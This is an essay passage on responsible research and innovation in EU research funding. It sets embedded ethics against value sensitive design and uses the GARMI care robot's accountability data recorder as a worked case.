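Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, has no successor to Science with and for Society. *Stop re-inventing the wheel* (2023) notes that calls for RRI research are now often part of technical calls on new technologies. This could favour embedding, because it puts social researchers in the same consortium as the engineers. It also leaves them dependent on technical partners for their share of the budget, which was Ana Viseu's difficulty at Cornell.

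The idea of RRI survives in the programme's regulation, which calls for citizens and civil society organisations to help design research agendas. ERA-LEARN's *Responsible Research & Innovation*, guidance for the partnerships through which the EU and other funders jointly support research, still starts from the five keys. But open science, the practice of sharing data and results early and widely, gained the most. Applicants must now explain how they will practise it, and evaluators count the answer towards the score for scientific excellence, a place in the marking scheme that RRI as a whole never had. Owen and colleagues hope that open science will lead researchers towards the older aims of RRI, since it includes involving citizens, but a team can share all its data without asking whether its project is a good idea.

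That is broadly the position in 2026, with a year of Horizon Europe left. Meanwhile, an older name, ELSA, has come back into use. By 2023 the Netherlands had set up 23 "ELSA labs" for AI, and *Stop re-inventing the wheel* criticises their founders for not referring to the RRI literature, although they shared many of RRI's aims.

### Does RRI tie ethics to the market?

In its 2022 article on medical AI, the Munich group gives a second reason for keeping embedded ethics apart from RRI. It argues that RRI aims to make technology acceptable and saleable, and cites as evidence von Schomberg's definition, which includes the terms "acceptability" and "marketable products". The group considers it crucial to keep ethical work separate from that effort, because combining them risks ethics washing and because an ethicist should be free to doubt that a technology is the right answer to a problem.

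This reading of the definition is unfair. Von Schomberg mentions marketable products as the things to be judged, and his criteria are ethical acceptability, sustainability and social desirability. By "acceptable" he means compatible with fundamental rights, not popular. He says that his criteria go "beyond simple market profitability", though a product may need to make a profit to survive. His account of responsibility is not just a sales technique, because one of his examples of good conduct is a firm withdrawing a legal product. The chemical company BASF had permission to grow a GM potato in the EU but announced in 2012, after long talks with campaign groups, that it would not market it.

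Yet the Munich group has a point. Von Schomberg also writes that building ethics into design "can lead to well accepted technological advances" and that BASF gained a good public image. Several of his examples of irresponsible innovation are projects that failed because their promoters dealt with objections too late. The Dutch government spent €300 million over 15 years on a national system of electronic patient records, and in 2011 the senate rejected it over privacy. Von Schomberg counts the wasted money as part of the irresponsibility. A reader could easily take such a case as a lesson in getting a product past its opponents.

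Official documents lean further that way. In its 2012 leaflet, the Commission says that the ethics key should increase the "acceptability" of results and that nobody should see ethics as a constraint. But ethics can't stop anything unless it is sometimes a constraint. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2011)809* (2011) reproduces a plan for Horizon 2020 that mentions promoting RRI and reinforcing public confidence in science in the same sentence.

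*Synthesizing an implementation framework for responsible research and innovation* (2019) reviews 29 academic and policy texts and finds three reasons for involving the public: to earn support for a product, to learn from people's experience, and to share responsibility for a problem. A developer who involves the public for the first reason need not change anything in response to what people say. One text recommends treating citizens as co-creators to get customers' "buy-in" from the start. The reviewers call this kind of inclusion "not necessarily responsive", and it would not count as RRI under von Schomberg's definition, which requires both sides to respond. The Munich criticism is therefore right about some of what people have done and written under the name of RRI, but it misreads the definition it quotes.

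The group also relies on the market. Later in the same article, it expects companies to adopt embedded ethics once someone has shown its value to "the bottom line", and says firms have a strong financial incentive to avoid harmful, badly informed products. Von Schomberg makes the same business case, quoting a Nokia manager who said that fixing a service in operation costs a thousand times as much as fixing it during design. In 2025, Tigard made a similar argument, promising companies a competitive advantage.

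An organization can consistently hope that ethical work will pay while telling the ethicist to ignore whether it does. Hospitals employ ethicists on roughly those terms. The separation the Munich group wants is therefore a good rule for the ethicist's job, but an RRI project could adopt it too. The rule is also hardest to follow where the employer expects a return.

### Ethicists on the company payroll

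Ethics and profit don't conflict when good ethics saves money, but they do when an ethicist advises a company to delay or abandon something profitable. The Munich group admits that developers may ignore ethical considerations that conflict directly with commercial incentives, and that a company can absorb ethics into its existing faith in markets and technical solutions.

The group is somewhat encouraged that large technology companies already employ ethicists, which it reads as a sign that firms will accept the idea. Hiring ethicists shows that a company will pay for advice, but it is little evidence that the company will follow it, and the group's own example suggests the opposite. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru says Google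 fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She had seniority, a team and an international reputation, far more than most embedded ethicists will have, and still could not get Google to let the paper go out under its name.

The case shows that an employed ethicist is exposed because the employer controls the job and may also control what the ethicist can publish. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell serious ethical work from ethics washing. One case cannot establish how companies usually treat their ethicists, since there is no public record when a manager quietly takes good advice, as there is when a dispute ends in a public departure. Of the Munich group's remedies, published reports of what remained in dispute would help most, but a company that dislikes a disagreement has an obvious reason to call it confidential. Moerenhout and colleagues address this directly by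 proposing a contract that guarantees the right to publish. They also propose paying ethicists from a grant or central body, which the Commission could have tried on a large scale under Horizon 2020.

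## Value sensitive design: building values into a product, with or without an ethicist on the team

With value sensitive design (VSD), a development team can address ethical questions without employing an ethicist. The designers do most of the ethical work themselves, using methods meant for people with no training in philosophy. This avoids the risk that the company will ignore or dismiss its ethicist, but the designers have to judge for themselves which values belong in the product, and critics doubt that VSD prepares them to do so.

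### From a value to a specification

VSD grew out of computing research in the 1990s, when engineers judged a system mainly by whether it was reliable, efficient and easy to use. The founders of VSD wanted them to apply moral criteria too, because a design can help some people and hinder others. The standard example is the bridges over the roads to Jones Beach. Robert Moses, a New York planner, designed them too low for buses, which kept out people without cars, many of them poor or Black. Scholars still dispute whether he intended to exclude them.

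In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) tell designers to identify both direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. In a hospital's record system, for example, the doctors who type the notes are direct stakeholders and the patients are usually indirect ones. Designers also have to distinguish stakeholders' values from the designers' own and from those the project openly supports.

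The work consists of three kinds of investigation:

- **Conceptual:** the team works out who the stakeholders are, which values the technology affects and what those values mean.
- **Empirical:** the team uses interviews, surveys or observation to learn how people experience the technology and what they care about.
- **Technical:** the team examines how an existing design helps or harms those values, or builds a new one that supports them.

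The team may start with any of these and should repeat the cycle, so that what it learns from a prototype can change its understanding of a value.

Engineers already break a broad aim into smaller requirements until each is specific enough to build. In *Ethics for the Digital Age*, Van den Hoven (2017) wants them to do the same with values such as privacy or justice, and he calls the resulting requirements "moral specs". One of his cases is a Dutch plan to put a smart electricity meter in every home. The meter could record a household's consumption every seven seconds, and with some effort an analyst could have worked out which film the household was watching. The upper house of parliament rejected the plan on data protection grounds.

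Van den Hoven does not spell out the specifications for a better meter, but they might look like this:

1. The value is privacy.
2. The norm is that the electricity company must not be able to tell what people are doing at home.
3. The requirement is that the meter sends only monthly totals, or encrypts its readings so that the company can add up a whole neighbourhood's consumption without seeing any one household's.

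Another team could start from privacy but choose a different norm, for instance that each household decides who sees its data. It would build a consent screen and keep the seven-second readings, and it too could say it had designed for privacy.

### A duty to innovate

Van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, connects VSD to responsible innovation through what he calls moral overload, which is having two obligations and being unable to meet both. Suppose a country can now save energy or protect privacy but not both, and a new kind of meter would let it do both later. Van den Hoven argues that the country has an obligation now to innovate. He calls this a second-order obligation because its purpose is to make other obligations easier to meet. He thinks it holds even when success is uncertain, although philosophers usually hold that people can only be obliged to do what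 they are able to do.

Responsible innovation, on this account, produces new designs that widen the options for solving moral problems. The designs may be physical objects, theories, software or institutions. The people involved must be able to find out the likely consequences and the alternatives, evaluate them by moral values, and turn the results into requirements.

The account gives engineers something constructive to do about ethics, and it fits the smart meter well. It does not fit SPICE, the British climate-engineering project, because redesigning the balloon or the hose would not have settled who should own a patent on cooling the planet. A duty to innovate also helps little when the right decision is to build nothing.

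In *Responsible Research and Innovation*, Eden, Jirotka and Stahl (2013) distinguish VSD from RRI by how much of the process each covers. They place VSD within software development, whereas RRI runs from the first funding call to the sale of a product. Their interviews with 67 people in and around British computing research show that the earlier stages matter, because grant applicants had to describe who would benefit from their work but nobody asked them about long-term harm, and a designer who joins after a project is funded is too late to change that.

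Jenkins, Spruit and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing value sensitive design, responsible research and innovation, and energy justice*, tentatively suggest using RRI for scientific development and VSD for products and services. They see VSD's clear assignment of responsibility to designers as a strength, whereas in RRI everyone shares responsibility. But the boundary between the two is partly habit. Some researchers have applied VSD to whole energy systems, and van den Hoven includes laws and organisations among the things people can design.

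### The objections

The objections that later critics repeat most often came from one of van den Hoven's doctoral students. Huits raised them in *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (2010) and published them again in a 2011 journal article under the name Manders-Huits.

She first objects that VSD has no clear method for identifying stakeholders. A company that only wants profit can stop once it has satisfied enough customers, but a team that wants to be fair has to consider everyone the product affects. With complex technology, the list of indirect stakeholders can be almost endless.

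Her next objection concerns the link between empirical and conceptual work. She imagines software that advises patients with aneurysms on their treatment without showing how it reaches its conclusions. If a survey finds that many patients fear for their autonomy, it is unclear what the designers should change, because patients may misunderstand the software or mean different things by "autonomy". The same problem arose in a real study Friedman co-wrote, which found that 67 per cent of web users were worried about security and 49 per cent about privacy. The researchers had not defined either term precisely, so it was hard to say what followed from the results.

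The most serious objection is that designers using VSD may infer what is right from what people happen to value, which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. Jenkins and colleagues repeat an extreme example from another critic: designers in Nazi Germany could have used VSD to build the regime's values into its technology. Huits adds that VSD offers no principle for choosing between conflicting values. UrbanSim, a planning simulation that is one of VSD's best-known projects, let stakeholders select indicators for whatever values mattered to them, and she sees no way to distinguish moral values from whims in this approach.

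### The replies, and what teams do in practice

Friedman and her co-authors had already accepted that facts about what people want do not establish what is right. Huits quotes them saying so, but points out that the same passage makes values depend on people's interests and desires within a culture. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reports their later answer that moral philosophy is "rife with disagreement", so VSD should not commit designers to one theory, though a team that wants a theory can add one.

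*Care centered value sensitive design*, Aimee van Wynsberghe's version for healthcare robots, draws on the ethics of care. According to *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, she groups all care values under attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and fits each design to its setting, task and users. Designers then know much more about what to look for, but values can still conflict, since a nurse who is attentive to one patient may have to keep another waiting.

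Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* gives the most direct answer to the charge of confusing what people value with what is right. The institute says it examines whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable before designing for them. In doing so, it concedes Huits's point, because someone now needs a standard for judging those values.

Friedman and colleagues now require designers to give reasons for the stakeholder groups they include, and consider the reasons for leaving others out equally important. Their motto is "progress, not perfection". Engineers still treat reliability as a useful criterion even though they release software that isn't perfectly reliable. This is a fair reply to objections about stakeholders and surveys, where a rough job is better than none. It is a weaker reply to the charge of committing the naturalistic fallacy, because a team that faithfully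 carries out its stakeholders' prejudices has made no progress.

Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies, published up to 2024, that applied VSD to AI. Of these, 34 included conceptual work and 21 included all three kinds of investigation, but only one reported repeating any of them. Researchers seldom explained how they had identified stakeholders. They usually relied on their own judgment to turn values into requirements, and in one study they acknowledged that "usually more than one translation is possible". Only two studies took their values from an explicit ethical theory. The review excluded studies that modified VSD, so it probably missed some teams that had added a theory. Even so, Huits's objections apply to much of this work.

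### Would an ethicist help?

Huits wanted the design team to state which ethical theory it was using and to include a "values advocate", who would justify the choice of stakeholders, make conflicts between values explicit, and question design decisions in light of the project's moral aims. This role is close to the one the Munich group described a decade later, so embedded ethics can be a way to repair VSD as well as an alternative to it.

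An ethicist would help most with the vague link between surveys and concepts. A good ethicist who was told that 67 per cent of users worry about security would go back and ask them what they are afraid of. An ethicist can also argue to the team that its stakeholders are wrong. But the design then depends on that argument, and hiring an ethicist does not settle whether it is right, because another ethicist might argue the opposite. With the aneurysm software, for example, an ethicist who cares most about outcomes might accept advice that nobody can explain if it kept more patients alive, while one who cares most about autonomy might refuse it.

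The objection therefore becomes one about the ethicist's judgment. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists among the main problems of VSD that it can hide its practitioners' voice and so give them unearned moral authority. An ethicist could make this worse, because engineers may defer to the expert. The Munich rule that ethicists must name and justify their theoretical position is the best protection, since colleagues can only dispute a judgment they can see. Without an ethicist, someone still makes the judgment, often an engineer who chooses between two versions of privacy without noticing that the choice is a moral one. It is better to argue about that choice openly. An ethicist has no special advantage in finding everyone the product affects.

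Designers may not listen to a values advocate. Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009) describe two attempts to bring ethics into technical projects in *Values and Pragmatic Action*, and found the results discouraging. In one, Michael Zimmer approached the designers of a wireless system that would let cars warn one another of hazards. The signals could also have let others track drivers. Some designers thought encrypting the data was enough protection, and others dismissed the threat. They reportedly rejected some stronger privacy measures as too costly or inefficient, and working groups cancelled planned privacy workshops. Zimmer was an outsider, so a member of the team might have done better.

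### Are values there to be found?

Huits wants designers to define values more firmly, but Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, think people working on RRI already treat values too much like fixed objects. They call this the "entity trap". Nouns such as "privacy" and "autonomy" make values sound like things a researcher can collect from a treaty or an interview, when they are shorthand for what people do as they weigh one thing against another. Someone who drives to work every day may value comfort over sustainability without ever having decided to. A doctor may sincerely respect autonomy and still not know what it requires when a patient comes in with a minor complaint for the third week in a row.

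Boenink and Kudina criticize von Schomberg's definition of RRI and the 2013 framework, but their criticism also applies to a VSD team that picks "autonomy" from a standard list and starts writing requirements. They would have the team study how people work now, what problem their routines solve, and how a new device might change what a value means to them. When two values conflict, the team can then reinterpret one of them instead of just ranking them. Boenink and Kudina admit that this takes a lot of time and gives the researcher a larger part in interpreting what people value.

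Friedman and colleagues hold that people and technology shape each other, and that the balance among a person's values can shift over time. Repeating the investigations would be the way to keep up with these changes, but only one of the 37 AI studies reported doing so.

### GARMI: from accountability to a data recorder

GARMI is a humanoid robot that engineers at the Technical University of Munich have been developing to assist older people, including in emergencies, rehabilitation and remote medical examinations. Breuer and colleagues describe how ethicists, lawyers and social scientists worked alongside the engineers from 2020, two years after the robotics programme began, when the engineers were building their first prototype. Two of the programme's roboticists also became full members of the embedded team, paid from the team's grant.

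The engineers were already meeting care workers and nursing students. They showed them videos of their research, assured them that the robot was nothing to fear, and had them operate a robot arm in a mock examination. The engineers asked for feedback, but they held these sessions mainly to get care workers to accept the robot. The ethicists and social scientists, who had come to observe, objected that the engineers would learn little about nursing this way.

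Breuer and colleagues describe their changing role with terms from Erik Fisher, whose midstream modulation was the basis of the STIR laboratory studies. Fisher classifies this kind of collaboration by where its values and skills come from. Their criticism of the acceptance sessions was problematization, which means challenging how the host project frames an issue. The embedded team then turned to augmentation, which means adding skills the engineers lacked. It brought three roboticists and three nursing experts together to build Lego models of the future of care robots, and later taught roboticists and lawyers to design focus groups. Its help with writing technical requirements for GARMI was facilitation, which means working towards the host's own goals. Their account of the GARMI study does not include Fisher's fourth mode, reform.

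The team developed the requirements in stages. The ethicists had been writing about responsibility as a philosophical concept, but the lawyers pointed out that accountability was more urgent, because a robot that moves among frail people may hurt someone. Investigators would need stored data to reconstruct what had happened and find out who was accountable, so the engineers proposed a data recorder. The focus groups then led the team to see accountability as a relationship among the people involved, including nurses, older users and programmers, all of whom should be able to understand the record. The team therefore added a display that shows the recorded events in a form non-experts can follow. The team also kept the stored data to a minimum to protect the people around the robot.

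VSD's three investigations would have divided the same work roughly as follows. This comparison is mine, not Breuer and colleagues'.

| Investigation | Work on GARMI that belongs here | What a VSD team might have done differently |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Moving from responsibility to accountability; legal and ethical analysis | Listed direct and indirect stakeholders at the start, including visitors and relatives |
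| Empirical | Interviews, the Lego workshop and focus groups | Asked care workers early on which values the robot affected |
| Technical | The recorder, its display and the limits on stored data | Written down each step from accountability to a feature, and tested the display with nurses |

Nearly everything in this case fits VSD. A VSD team with a lawyer and a good interviewer could have arrived at the same recorder without an ethicist. The meaning of accountability changed after the team listened to people, which is the kind of change VSD's repeated investigations are meant to produce and the kind of reinterpretation Boenink and Kudina recommend. The criticism of the acceptance sessions is harder to attribute to VSD, because a VSD team could have run those sessions itself and counted them as empirical work. It took people with some distance from the engineers' goals to notice that the sessions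 were used more to teach care workers than to learn from them.

The focus groups also went wrong. The researchers had prepared modest scenarios based on the laboratory's current work, but members of the public kept turning to superintelligence and to robots replacing nurses altogether. The team regarded both subjects as outside its study, and the roboticists were especially disappointed. Discussing superintelligence does little to help design a data recorder, but whether robots will replace nurses is a reasonable question to ask the makers of a care robot. By treating that question as a digression, the team came close to the narrow kind of consultation it had criticised earlier. The groups of healthcare workers were more useful for the design.

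GARMI is better evidence than most that embedded work can change a machine, because the recorder and the display are specific features with a traceable history. But the report, like the others from Munich, comes from the participants and has no comparison project. The participants say the effects on engineers were strongest among the two roboticists who belonged to the embedded team. GARMI is also a single academic project, at a university that supports such collaboration. The embedded researchers did not depend on the engineers for money, and each discipline had its own equal share of the grant. Even with more than four years, their doctoral students found it hard to fit joint work around their own degrees. An ethicist employed by a company with a product due in nine months would have few of these advantages.
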